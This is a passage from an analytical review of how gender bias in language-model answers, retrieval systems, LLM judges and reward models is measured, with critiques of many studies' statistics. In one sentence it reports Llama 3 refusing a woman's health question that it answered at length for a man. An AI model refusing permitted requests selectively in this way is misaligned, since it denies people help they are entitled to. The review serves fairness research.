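A higher Shannon entropy, a higher corrected type-token ratio and a lower Maas index each indicate a more varied vocabulary. None of the three depends on what the words mean. The agentic-only, communal-only and balanced answers used earlier to explain ROUGE-L each have eight words, with no repeats, and so does the nonsense sentence about tall, rich and lucky leaders. All four therefore have a Shannon entropy of 3 bits, a corrected type-token ratio of 2 and a Maas index of 0.

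For whole categories of questions, the formulas showed almost no bias. Of 48 comparisons (four models, four categories and three measures), one was significant, and chance alone would produce about two. However, the test was not very sensitive because it compared all the answers for women with all the answers for men, instead of comparing the two answers to each question. Large differences between questions could therefore have hidden a small but consistent gap.

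To look at individual questions, Prabhune and colleagues ran each version 50 times. The share of questions with a significant difference ranged from 1% to 38%, depending on the model, category and measure; chance would produce about 5%. Their description of such differences as rare is fair for GPT-4 Turbo, whose share never exceeded 9%, but not for Llama 3 on health questions, where all three measures were above 30%. In one example, Llama 3 answered a man's health question at length and refused the woman's version.

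Differences like these can cancel out in a category average if some questions get fuller answers for men and others for women. Someone who asks only one of those questions can still get the less complete answer.

The printed examples also contain differences that the formulas would not measure. Asked how to choose a university, GPT-3.5 Turbo put academic programs first for boys and campus safety first for girls. Two such lists can have the same length and equally varied vocabulary.

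Prabhune and colleagues then had GPT-4o judge which answer in each pair contained more information. It chose the man's answer in 70% to 81% of Llama 3's pairs, depending on the category, and in 44% to 56% of GPT-4 Turbo's. In the published procedure, however, the man's answer always came first, so a preference for the first position could explain some of its lead. Such a preference is unlikely to explain why the lead was so much larger for Llama 3, unless the judge relied more on position because Llama 3's answers were harder to tell apart.

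The judge also picked a winner in at least 93% of pairs. Prabhune and colleagues take this as evidence of substantial differences in most individual cases, but they did not test whether the judge would pick a winner almost as often between two answers to the same version of a question.

Their remedy merges the two answers:

1. The model rewrites the user's question from a woman's and from a man's perspective.
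2. It answers both versions separately.
3. It combines the answers, with an instruction to keep all the information from each.
4. If the result doesn't have higher entropy than both originals, the model tries up to two more prompts that ask for a richer text or more options. The version with the highest entropy becomes the final answer.

The researchers tested the procedure only on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The merged answer had higher entropy than both originals for 78% to 90% of questions, depending on the category. This is expected because the procedure selects for entropy and combining two texts usually adds words. The final answers for men and women did not differ significantly in entropy, but neither had the original answers when compared by category.

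Merging the answers may still be useful. A merged list about universities would give everyone advice on both academic programs and safety. Merging would help less with leadership advice if both original answers were agentic, because the merged answer would only name more agentic traits.

### Essay feedback and a baseline for chance

A baseline for chance was part of the design when Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2025), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, tested feedback on 600 student essays. Six models gave the feedback, and the researchers changed the gender cues in two ways:

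- **Implicit cues:** they swapped gendered words inside the essay, such as "he" and "she" or "cowboys" and "cowgirls", and did not mention the student's gender.
- **Explicit cues:** they left the essay alone and described its author as John from an all-boys school, Emily from an all-girls school or Alex from a mixed school.

The researchers turned each piece of feedback into a vector and measured the cosine distance between pairs, which is 0 when two vectors point in the same direction and grows as their directions diverge. They then used a permutation test to compare the average distance with the averages they got after shuffling the group labels 5,000 times.

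A model's wording varies partly by chance. If two attempts at the same essay differ by 0.16, only a distance above 0.16 between the "he" and "she" versions is evidence of bias. Du and colleagues therefore sent 300 unchanged essays to the models a second time. These baseline distances were within 0.0003 of the shuffled average, whereas changing male words to female ones raised the distance by 0.0075 to 0.0107.

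The table gives effect sizes in standard deviations for the cosine distances. "None" means no significant difference.

| Model | Male words changed to female | Female words changed to male | John or Emily |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.26 | None | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.28 | None | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.29 | None | None |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen | 0.28 | None | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.29 | None | None |
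| Llama 3 8B | 0.27 | None | 1.19 |

All six models reacted to implicit gender cues, but only in one direction, and three also reacted to explicit ones. Du and colleagues suggest that the other three have safeguards that work on explicit mentions of gender but not on cues inside an essay.

Sending the same essay twice as a baseline rules out random variation, but not differences caused by feedback repeating gendered words or names from the prompt. Feedback on the altered essay may mention "cowgirls", and feedback for Emily may use her name, which changes the vector even if the advice is identical. The researchers could have replaced gendered words in the feedback with neutral ones before measuring. Repetition is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, since it should also have produced a difference when female words were changed to male ones.

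The baseline figures are puzzling. For GPT-5 mini, two pieces of feedback on the same essay were 0.1610 apart on average, and the shuffled average was 0.1612. According to the paper, shuffling pairs feedback on different essays, so the shuffled average should be much larger. Either the feedback was so generic that the essay hardly mattered, or the calculation did not match the feedback by essay as described. The analysis needs to be rerun before anyone relies on the exact sizes.

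Distance also doesn't show which student got better feedback, and Du and colleagues did not score quality separately. They did count phrases that support a student's autonomy, such as "you could explore", in samples of 50 texts. GPT-4o mini's feedback scored 28.0 for John, 27.1 for Emily and 25.5 for Alex, whose gender was not stated. Du and colleagues stress that John got more support than Emily, but a simple preference for boys doesn't explain why Alex got the least.

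The results suggest that a developer who scored feedback by its similarity in meaning to a reference would probably not notice such a bias. A shift of about 0.01 is small next to an ordinary distance of about 0.16 between texts.

### Fluency and balanced traits

In *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models*, Mahesh (2025) measured whether a single text contains both agentic and communal traits. This is much closer to the problem with the startup answer than comparing men with women, as the studies of care, advice and essays all do. Models completed sentences such as "The engineer was" for 20 occupations. A completion counted as balanced if it included at least one of ten agentic words, such as "decisive", and at least one of ten communal words, such as "supportive".

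The quality measure was perplexity, which indicates how predictable a text is to another language model, here GPT-2:

- perplexity = exp(average of −log *p*), where *p* is the probability GPT-2 gives each word after the words before it

A perplexity of 20 means that GPT-2 was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. Researchers often treat low perplexity as a sign of fluency. Mahesh compared plain prompts, with and without filtering the results, against several ways to control the traits.

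| Method | Balanced sentences | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a plain prompt | 0% | About 65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B with a plain prompt | 0% | 111 |
| Forcing a word of either kind | 0% | 20 |
| Forcing a word of each kind | 100% | 30 |
| Training on 750 balanced examples | 99.9% | 68 |
| Training on 750 preferences for balanced sentences | 4.5% | 77 |
| Removing gender information from the model's vectors | 0.1% | 34 |

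A developer who chose a method by perplexity alone would have picked the most fluent one, which produced no balanced sentences. About 72% of its sentences had only agentic words and 28% had only communal ones.

Comparing perplexity across the whole table is unfair, because the two methods that force words used a version of GPT-2 to write the sentences, and GPT-2 naturally assigns low perplexity to such text. Comparing those two methods with each other is safer. Requiring both kinds of trait worsened perplexity from 20 to 30. Training a Llama model on balanced examples gave about the same perplexity as GPT-4o with a plain prompt, but Mahesh does not report the Llama model's perplexity before training.

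Clichés also score well on perplexity. When the method had to include both kinds of word, it produced stock phrases such as "confident and caring" and used only 13 of the 100 possible pairs. The model trained on balanced examples used all 100.

Responses to the plain prompts did not lean towards agentic traits. GPT-4o used no listed trait in 87% of its sentences, and used agentic and communal traits about equally in the rest. Llama 3.3 wrote ten times as many sentences with only communal words as with only agentic ones. These were short sentences about nurses and plumbers as well as engineers, so they don't show what the same models would recommend to a chief executive.

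Mahesh's conclusion that preference training cannot teach a model to combine two kinds of trait is too broad for one experiment, especially since the preference training used a learning rate a quarter as high as the training on examples. Li and colleagues made summaries fairer with preference tuning, although they aimed for fair representation rather than a strict rule about which words must appear.

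The plain prompts didn't include a simple request for both kinds of trait, so they don't show whether one would have worked. A rule requiring both would also be easy to satisfy without improving the advice. For example, the startup answer would pass if it recommended being assertive, competitive, aggressively persistent and friendly.

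## Retrieved documents and the coverage of viewpoints

A RAG system can introduce bias before the model generates an answer. Most documents in the collection may favor one kind of trait, or the retriever may select an unrepresentative sample. Suppose a company's library has 100 articles on leadership, of which 55 emphasize agentic traits and 45 emphasize communal ones. If the retriever returns ten articles and nine of them emphasize agentic traits, those articles make up 90% of the model's sources but only 55% of the library.

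Retrievers can concentrate on one view in this way. *MULTI3IR* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended questions, tested three retrievers that handle both images and text, and their top 20 results clustered around one dominant perspective. The researchers found the missing documents by searching with a description of each perspective, so the problem lay in how the system turned the original question into a vector. A developer could likewise have a leadership-coaching system run separate searches for assertive and supportive leadership, but would first have to decide that both belong in the answer.

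Gendered wording can affect the ranking too. Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*, cite earlier findings that retrievers often score the male version of a document higher than a female or neutral one. They give "how to become CEO" as a query where this wording should make no difference. In the five retrievers they examined, the parts that carried the gender signal also helped match documents to the words of the query, so suppressing that signal could make the matching worse. Their test swapped gendered terms in otherwise identical documents, so it doesn't establish whether a retriever scores "decisive" higher than "supportive".

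### From the collection to the answer

*Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues, 2026) measured gender bias at each stage of a RAG system. The system retrieved from a collection of Wikipedia introductions to historical figures. Each of the 220 questions asked for a person in a given occupation and offered a man and a woman who both fit, such as Plato and Susanne Langer for a philosopher. The bias score is the share of women minus the share of men, so -1 means only men and +1 means only women. If the system answers every question, the share of men is (1 - score) / 2.

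| Stage | Bias score | Share of men |
|---|---|---|
| The collection | -0.491 | 75% |
| The top document retrieved | -0.800 | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B without retrieval | -0.073 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with one document | -0.800 | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with five documents | -0.664 | 83% |

The retriever selected documents that were even more male-dominated than the collection as a whole. Qwen 2.5 7B, which had been close to even-handed, shifted towards men when given one document, from -0.255 to -0.791. Gemma 2 and Mistral 7B refused nearly all the questions without retrieval, but with one document they answered most of them and strongly favoured men.

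However, the instructions were to choose based on the documents, so a model that chose Plato after being given documents about him was following instructions. The test also counts people, not traits. Zhao and colleagues treat an even split as the target only because both candidates fitted every question, and they stress that it need not be the target for other questions.

They found that a simple formula predicts much of the bias in the answers:

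- answer bias ≈ the model's own bias + the sum of (weight × document bias) over all positions in the list

The formula's weights differ between models because some rely mainly on the first document and others on later ones. With two documents, the formula explained about 99% of the variation in gender bias, even for arrangements not used to fit it. With five documents, it worked well for Llama but explained only 40% of the variation for Gemma.

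Zhao and colleagues then used the formula to choose documents that were as relevant as possible while keeping the predicted bias within 0.1 of zero. The measured gender bias fell within that limit in nine of 12 combinations of model and number of documents. Llama's score with two documents went from -0.8 to 0.02. The chosen documents were somewhat less relevant as a result. On a scale from 0 for the least relevant of 20 candidate documents to 1 for the most relevant, they averaged 0.89 for gender and 0.93 in a parallel test on politics, where the collection was balanced. Zhao and colleagues attributed the greater loss of relevance for gender to the shortage of documents about women.

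A cruder remedy is to include equal numbers of documents associated with men and with women in the results. *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses this method as a baseline. Either method could be adapted to leadership advice, but somebody would have to label the documents by the traits they recommend instead of by gender.

### Stereotyped documents and model size

Biographies are skewed mainly in whom they cover. In *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025) instead used openly stereotyped text. Their collection had about 64,000 single sentences, 22,000 of them on gender. Each stereotype, such as "women don't know how to drive", had a counterpart about the other group, so they could let a model retrieve only stereotypes, only reversed stereotypes or a mixture, ten sentences at a time.

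The questions came from BBQ, a widely used test of bias. In one, a man and a woman are late for a board meeting, and the model has to identify the secretary. The text doesn't contain enough information to tell, so the correct answer is "unknown". The bias score is the percentage of stereotyped answers minus the percentage of answers that reverse the stereotype.

On gender questions of this kind, stereotyped documents raised the score in all 16 models, by 0.2 to 14 points. The increase was clear in ten models, where the 95% confidence intervals with and without retrieval did not overlap. The score rose from 10.0 to 24.0 for a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, and from 2.1 to 9.7 for OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. Documents generally had much less effect when the question included enough information to answer it.

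Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala write that reversed stereotypes lowered gender bias in every model, but their own figures show the bias score rising slightly in three of the 16. They also write that all three retrievers they compared increased bias, but with one retriever the score fell in two of five models. The mixed collection raised the score in eight of the 16 models and lowered it in the other eight, so retrieval did not increase bias with every kind of document.

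The number of stereotyped documents also did not fully determine the result. BM25, an older keyword-matching method, retrieved the smallest share of stereotyped sentences (46%) but produced the highest score in four of the five models.

One remedy was to have GPT-3.5 first condense the retrieved sentences into a neutral summary, which lowered the score in all four models tested. This would probably do little for leadership advice, because an article praising decisive leaders contains no claim about women that a summary could remove.

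Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Side of the Coin*, used documents that nobody had deliberately written to contain stereotypes. They asked seven models whether they agreed with each of 1,000 stereotyped sentences, 173 of them about gender, with and without three retrieved passages. The table shows how often the models agreed with the gender stereotypes when the passages came from web pages. Contriever is a retriever that finds passages by comparing vectors.

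| Model | No retrieval | BM25 | Contriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.3% | 54.3% | 67.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 57.8% | 59.0% | 65.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.6% | 23.1% | 41.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.4% | 6.9% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.3% | 37.0% | 38.2% |
| GLM-4-Flash | 20.2% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| GLM-4-Plus | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |

Zhang, Li and colleagues conclude that retrieval tends to make small models less fair and large ones fairer. The web results for gender fit this conclusion. Agreement rose in the first three models, which have 1 to 8 billion parameters, and fell in the rest. The pattern was less regular with Wikipedia as the source. Mistral 7B's agreement fell to 52% or 54%, depending on the retriever, and Llama 3 70B's rose slightly with one retriever.

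The choice of retriever sometimes had a large influence on the results for gender, although they describe it as relatively minor. Llama 3 8B agreed with 23% of the stereotypes after a keyword search of the web and with 41% after a vector search. For Llama 3.2 1B on Wikipedia, the figures were 22% and 56%.

The cause of the jump in the smallest model is uncertain. The web pages came from a benchmark of questions on subjects such as finance, sport and films, so many were probably unrelated to the stereotypes. A model with only a billion parameters may answer less cautiously when any long text precedes the question, slanted or not. A comparison with deliberately irrelevant passages would have been useful.

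Zhang, Li and colleagues also had each model screen the retrieved passages for bias before answering. With vector search on the web, this cut Llama 3 8B's agreement with gender stereotypes from 41% to 6%, but Mistral 7B's rose from 66% to 68%. Like the neutral summary, this screening targets prejudice, so it could leave a collection of articles about competitive founders unchanged.

### A demographic cue in the query

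Retrieval can also produce a difference between groups if a cue in the question changes which documents the system finds. Oliveira, Silva and Fontão (2025), in *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested this on small models classifying the sentiment of texts. They combined 100 texts with 21 cues about race, gender, sexual orientation or age to make 2,100 pairs of queries, each pair having one query with the cue and one without. For each query, the system retrieved four online comments that people had already labeled as toxic or not.

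In 28.5% of the pairs, adding a cue changed the number of toxic comments retrieved. It changed the final sentiment label in 18% of pairs for Mistral 7B, 30% for Llama 3.2 3B and 33% for a model from Nvidia. Gender cues accounted for 13% of the changes in retrieval and 11% to 15% of the changes in labels, while racial cues accounted for about half of each.

These percentages are gender's share of all the changes, not the rate at which gender cues caused them. Calculating that rate requires knowing how many of the 21 cues were about gender, which the paper doesn't report. If three were, they would make up 14% of the cues, so a 13% share of the retrieval changes would be about average. Oliveira and colleagues also don't report testing a neutral addition, such as a remark about the weather, so some of the changes may have come from adding words of any kind.

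If the same happens with leadership questions, a search could return different articles for a user who mentions being a woman than for a man who asks the same question. The two could then get different advice even if the model treats them alike. Paired prompts would reveal the difference in the answers, but a researcher would also have to compare the retrieved articles to find out where it arose.

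### Measuring which views are present

Coverage measures compare the views in a text or set of documents with the views that should be there, so they can detect one-sided emphasis in a single answer without any gender cue.

The simplest tests check whether each view appears at all. Agrawal and colleagues report that in BERDS, one of the few perspective tests in their dataset survey, retrievers found every perspective for only 40% of questions. *Learning Marginal Viewpoint Utility for Budgeted Evidence Selection in RAG* (2026) describes a way to choose documents by the viewpoints they add. It warns against choosing them by varied wording instead, since passages that sound different may support the same view. For example, an article on "fierce resolve" would add little to one on "grit".

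Checking only whether each view is present is a lenient standard, because coverage is complete even if nine retrieved articles favour assertive leaders and one favours supportive leaders. The same 2026 paper also uses a stricter score, which gives a view half credit for one supporting source and full credit for two or more. The nine-to-one set would get 1 for the assertive view and 0.5 for the supportive one, an average of 0.75, while a set split eight to two would get full marks.

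### The Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance takes into account the proportions of different views. Imagine the views in the sources as heaps of sand along a line, with taller heaps for more common views, and the views in the answer as a second set of heaps. The distance is the least work needed to turn one set into the other, where work is the amount of sand moved times how far it moves.

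To apply it to leadership traits, put communal views at -1 and agentic views at +1. Suppose the sources are 55% agentic and 45% communal, while the answer is 100% agentic. Turning the sources' distribution into the answer's means moving the communal 45% from -1 to +1, a distance of 2:

- Wasserstein distance = 0.45 × 2 = 0.9

The table applies the same calculation to other answers based on these sources.

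| Agentic share of the answer | Share that has to move | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| 80% | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 55% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 30% | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The startup CEO answer would have a distance of 0.9 from sources that are 55% agentic, even if it were perfectly faithful and relevant. An evenly split answer would score slightly worse than one that matched the sources. The distance also doesn't show which way an answer leans, since answers that are 80% and 30% agentic get the same score, so a report should include the percentages too.

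With only two positions, the distance is twice the difference in shares. It becomes more useful when there are positions in between. In *WARP*, Thakur, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) prefer it for opinions because it penalises large errors more than small ones. On their seven-step scale, mistaking a delighted hotel guest for a furious one counts six times as much as being one step out. Some common alternatives ignore the distance between steps.

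Leadership traits are harder to place on a single scale than hotel reviews are. Advice to be both decisive and warm would score 0, the midpoint, and so would advice to be well organised, which is neither especially agentic nor especially communal in the everyday sense. Separate scales for agentic and communal content would distinguish the two kinds of advice.

### Tests of an opinion-aware system

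Agrawal and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance to test their own retrieval system, which prepares documents before anyone asks a question:

1. A language model identifies each subject that a document discusses.
2. For each subject it notes the opinion, its strength, the emotions and the kind of evidence, along with details about the author, such as business size.
3. The system stores a separate copy of the document for each subject, with these notes attached, and searches the copies.

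They compared it with ordinary retrieval from the same material, using posts from an online forum for sellers and reviews of three hotels. Neither set of questions concerned leadership or gender. They scored sentiment from -30 (strongly negative) to +30 (strongly positive) and measured the distance between the sentiment of 20 retrieved documents and that of the whole collection.

| Source | Ordinary retrieval | Opinion-aware retrieval | Reduction |
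|---|---|---|---|
| Seller forum | 8.87 | 7.24 | 18% |
| Hotel in Las Vegas | 15.31 | 9.17 | 40% |
| Hotel in Bangkok | 19.15 | 14.54 | 24% |
| Hotel in Honolulu | 12.88 | 6.75 | 48% |

The retrieved documents were closer to the collection in all four cases. The smallest improvement is the least certain, because Agrawal and colleagues report significant results on the forum for 10, 40 and 60 documents but not for the 20 used here. They also acknowledge that their choice of subjects that divided opinion may exaggerate the benefit.

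Much of the improvement may come from splitting the documents. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the notes, splitting alone gave a wider spread of sentiment on the forum than the full system did, though the full system did better when Mistral Large wrote them.

These distances describe the retrieved documents. To test the answers, five colleagues of the researchers compared 48 pairs of answers to questions about the forum, without knowing which system had produced which. They were asked only which answer better reflected a diverse and holistic range of opinions, and they chose the opinion-aware system's answer in 38 pairs (79.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 65% to 89.5%). The result shows that the colleagues noticed the property the system was built to produce, but not that they found its answers more accurate or useful.

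The system also narrowed the range of authors represented in the 20 documents from the forum. The share of business-size categories represented fell from 78.3% to 68.1%, and the share of experience levels fell from 81.2% to 75.6%. Agrawal and colleagues explain that ordinary retrieval had picked up a wide range of authors partly through off-topic posts. Among on-topic posts, coverage of both attributes rose. But the new system also found 43% more of those posts, and a larger set usually includes more kinds of author, so the rise doesn't prove that the system chose them more evenly. The forum data on authors did not include gender.

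The follow-up, *WARP*, chose documents to reduce the distance. One version adds documents one at a time, each time taking the one that brings the set closest to the target. With a target of 55% agentic and room for 20 documents, it would aim for 11 agentic and nine communal ones. Across a seller forum, hotel reviews and car reviews, the version best suited to each reduced the distance by 43% to 80% compared with ordinary retrieval.

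The improvement in the answers was less clear. With five documents per question, a panel of five LLM judges preferred the one-at-a-time version's answers in 51 of 156 comparisons, preferred those from ordinary retrieval in 8, and rated the other 97 as ties.

### When the collection itself is slanted

The main objection to both systems is that their target normally comes from the collection, so an answer that reproduces a slanted collection gets a perfect score. A collection of mostly founders' memoirs could be 90% agentic because of who writes memoirs and which ones publishers buy, regardless of what most managers or researchers believe.

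Agrawal and colleagues also respond to a related worry that their system might amplify fringe or harmful views. They defend proportional representation because it gives rare views little space, and they add that hidden filtering is worse because users can't check what it removed. This is a reasonable answer about fringe views, but it doesn't work for a slanted collection, where a view that is common among people can look rare. Their theory also includes a term to protect demographic groups, but it compares each group's views in the retrieved documents with that group's views in the population, which they again estimate from the collection.

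An outside standard would make the slant measurable. For example, if a survey of leadership experts found that 55% of their recommendations were agentic, and 90% of the recommendations in the company's library were agentic, the library would exceed the standard by 35 percentage points.

| Agentic share of the answer | Distance from the library | Distance from the experts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.2 | 0.9 |
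| 90% | 0 | 0.7 |
| 55% | 0.7 | 0 |

The two targets rank the answers in different orders. The library itself is 0.7 away from the experts, and its owner could find this out before the system answers any questions.

Thakur and colleagues' method accepts a target from outside the collection, such as star ratings or figures adjusted to match a survey. They describe the target as an input, not a claim about the true population. For leadership, somebody would still have to choose a standard of balance, and a survey of experts could also be slanted. A better target also can't supply missing documents. If the library has only two articles on supportive leadership, no selection method can retrieve nine, so the library's owner would have to add more.

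## Language models and people as judges of bias

A language model can classify "make time for people who disagree with you" as advice to listen, even though the sentence contains no word from the usual trait lists. An LLM judge might therefore detect one-sided advice that word lists and overlap metrics miss. Its success depends on what it is told to look for and on whether it has a gender bias of its own.

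### How researchers set up a judge

An LLM judge receives written instructions, the user's request and one or more answers. It either scores a single answer, for example from 0 to 5, or compares two. A reward model also scores answers, but usually without written criteria. Developers train it on people's choices between pairs of answers, then train chatbots to write answers it scores highly, so a bias in the reward model can spread to the chatbot.

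Comparing two answers makes small differences easier to detect, but their order can affect the verdict. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, moved the better of two answers from first place to second. This reversed 8% of the correct verdicts by DeepSeek-R1 and 53% of those by GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders. The judge in *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, GPT-4o, gave a positive score when the first text of a pair contained more of a given kind of language. For each pair of texts, one for a woman and one for a man, the researchers combined the two runs:

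- final score = (score with the woman's text first - score with the man's text first) / 2

Suppose the woman's text is more communal by 1 point, and the judge always adds 1 point to whichever text comes first. The score is 1 + 1 = 2 when the woman's text comes first and -1 + 1 = 0 when it comes second. The final score is (2 - 0) / 2 = 1, so the position effect cancels out.

The instructions also determine how readily a judge finds a difference. Van Koevering and Field asked four separate questions, on which of two writers seemed more competent, senior, smart and powerful, and allowed a tie on each. The judge in the persuasion study was told to avoid a score of zero where possible, even if the difference was minor. This makes a judge more sensitive, but also produces scores for trivial differences. Over 150 pairs, those scores should largely cancel out unless they consistently favour one gender.

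### Checks on the persuasion study's judge

The researchers tested their judge in several ways, using texts written by Llama 3.3. Each correlation in the table is between two lists of 19 average differences, with one difference for each category of language.

| Check | Messages | Arguments | Explanation it makes less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B judges the same texts | 0.852 | 0.814 | The pattern is a quirk of GPT-4o |
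| Neutral terms replace words such as "woman" and "man" | 0.991 | 0.987 | GPT-4o reacts to the gendered words themselves |
| The two texts swap places | 75.2% of scores consistent | 80.9% of scores consistent | Most scores depend on the order |
| People compare the texts | Same direction | Same direction | Only language models perceive the pattern |

Using a second language model as a judge can't rule out a bias that both models share. If their training texts contain the same stereotypes, both may misjudge a message in the same way.

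The correlations also compare only the order of the 19 categories, so the correlation would still be 1 if the second judge had found every difference to be half as large. In a further check on texts by GPT-5-mini in 15 other languages, the researchers translated the Vietnamese replies into English and had GPT-4o judge them again. The correlation was 0.92, but the overall size of the gender gap differed by about half.

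The test with neutral terms was much more demanding for arguments than for messages. Few messages contained gendered terms, so most stayed the same and a high correlation was almost certain. Most arguments contained them, including 73% of those for men, so the arguments' correlation of 0.987 is more informative. Some arguments would still have revealed their audience, for example by mentioning reproductive rights.

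For the human check, seven volunteers compared 150 pairs of messages and 11 paid online workers compared 140 pairs of arguments. Scoring 19 categories would have been tiring, so they answered two broad questions. The volunteers chose which message sounded warmer, more emotional, more caring or more focused on togetherness, and which sounded more practical, more direct, or more focused on facts, achievements or goals. The answers support the general pattern but can't confirm the judge's scores for each category. The second question also measures agentic traits only loosely, since a practical, factual message need not be assertive.

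The researchers used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how much the annotators agreed about individual pairs. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. The paper gives the range as "0.09 to 20.2", but 20.2 is presumably a misprint for 0.202.

Such low agreement is compatible with a clear overall trend. Suppose every annotator picks the woman's message as the warmer one 60% of the time, whatever the pair. Two annotators will then agree on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of pairs, barely more than the 50% expected from random guessing. But annotators will pick the woman's message in about 180 of 300 answers, and random guessing would rarely produce more than 170. The average is therefore much more reliable than the judgement of any one message.

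All these checks involve comparing texts for women with texts for men. They don't show that GPT-4o can tell whether a single answer contains too little communal advice.

### Automated scores against human ratings of bias

*Decoding Biases* (Kumar, Sahay and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an LLM judge agrees with people about which chatbots are more biased. Llama 3 wrote provocative statements about one gender and a matching version of each about the other. Six chatbots replied to both versions of about 500 statements, and GPT-4o scored the bias in each reply from 0 (completely neutral) to 5 (extreme).

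One pair began with the statement that a boy is naturally more inclined towards science and technology than a girl, and Llama 2 7B objected to the generalisation. When the second statement favoured the girl, the model supported it before warning against stereotypes. A program that measures sentiment rated the two replies nearly the same, at 0.99 and 0.995, because both were cheerful and polite, whereas the LLM judge scored them 0 and 3.

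Online workers then compared about 100 pairs of replies from each chatbot, and the researchers counted the pairs in which most workers saw different ideas in the two replies. The table also gives the average gap that the judge and the sentiment program each found between the two replies.

| Chatbot | Pairs with different ideas | Judge's gap | Sentiment gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 26.1% | 0.69 | 0.202 |
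| Llama 2 13B | 15.2% | 0.67 | 0.183 |
| Mistral 7B | 9.6% | 0.67 | 0.216 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.3% | 0.59 | 0.246 |
| Llama 2 70B | 9.1% | 0.56 | 0.165 |
| GPT-4 | 5.1% | 0.52 | 0.203 |

Kumar and colleagues report that the judge ranked the chatbots exactly as people did, which is true apart from a tie. But the human ratings of Mistral, Mixtral and the largest Llama are within half a percentage point of each other, a difference of less than one pair when each chatbot has about 100. The evidence for agreement comes mostly from the extremes, where people and the judge both ranked Llama 2 7B first and GPT-4 last. The sentiment program clearly did worse, since it ranked GPT-4 third.

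The human ratings were also an unreliable standard. When workers rated single replies for bias and similar qualities, their agreement was between 0.01 and 0.20 by Cohen's kappa, which uses a scale like that of alpha.

This judge would probably place the startup answer low on its scale. The higher levels describe replies that reinforce stereotypes or generalise about gender, and the answer doesn't mention gender.

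### Gender bias in the scoring models

A scoring model can also reward bias. Researchers first showed this for metrics such as BERTScore, which represent words as vectors. BERTScore matches each word in an answer with the reference word closest in meaning, so it can give credit for synonyms. But the vectors also contain associations between jobs and genders.

One reference sentence in *BERTScore is Unfair* (2022) says a manager has more money than an attendant because "the manager is more senior". One candidate answer replaced "the manager" in that phrase with "she" and the other with "he". The reference doesn't specify the manager's gender, so the two should score the same. On a scale where 0 is the lowest score in the test and 100 is the highest, BERTScore gave the "he" version 71 and the "she" version 44. For a similar sentence about a nurse who needed help, the "she" version scored 73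 and the "he" version 53.

The researchers traced the cause in MoverScore, a related metric, which matched "she" with "nurse" but "he" only with "the" in a sentence about a nurse. Across 396 pairs, the average score difference was 7 to 21 points for the five metrics built on language models. It was under 1.3 points for ROUGE and other overlap metrics, because neither pronoun appears in the reference. Metrics that capture more of the meaning were also more affected by stereotypes. The test covered only pronouns, so it doesn't show whether BERTScore would score "decisive" higher than "supportive" in a text about a manager.

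Reward models have similar problems. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, gave them 242 pairs of sentences, one fitting a gender stereotype and the other contradicting it. Of 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly preferred the stereotyped sentences and none preferred the others. ArmoRM-8B, for example, preferred the stereotyped sentence in about two thirds of pairs. The same model had practically no preference on another test, which compared "she" and "he" in sentences about occupations, so a developer who ran only that test would have considered it unbiased.

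A model's general ranking also did not predict its gender bias. Across 24 models, scores on RewardBench, the standard test of reward models, had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy on safety and ethics questions but -0.09 with the amount of gender bias on the pronoun test.

Avoiding stereotypes can also make a scoring model worse at its main task. InternLM2-7B preferred an irrelevant sentence to a relevant but stereotyped one in 56% of pairs across all types of stereotype. The preference reversed when the prompt explicitly asked for a continuation of the text, so the result depends heavily on the prompt's wording.

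Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, studied how the effects carry into training. They used a reward model called Skywork to score identical answers to male and female versions of requests that deserve the same answer whatever the person's gender. Skywork gave the higher score under the male version in 73.8% of comparisons.

A fixed bonus for male requests would do no harm in training, which compares answers only with other answers to the same request. But the bonus was not fixed. Answers originally written for the male version gained an average of 0.379 points when scored under it, and answers written for the female version gained only 0.088. This can be split into two parts:

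- general preference for the male version = (0.379 + 0.088) / 2 ≈ 0.23
- bonus for matching the gender in the request = (0.379 - 0.088) / 2 ≈ 0.15

The second part encourages a chatbot to write differently for men and women. Demir and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to maximise the reward, using pairs of requests that differed in gender or race. The model's scores for equal treatment fell on all four criteria, but a developer who watched only its quality score on unrelated questions would have seen steady improvement.

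*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) reports that reward models can systematically reward harmful stereotypes, and that prompting them to reflect a particular group's preferences is not enough to fix this. In image generation, *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that reward models developed to measure quality reinforced gender stereotypes and led to more sexualised images of women.

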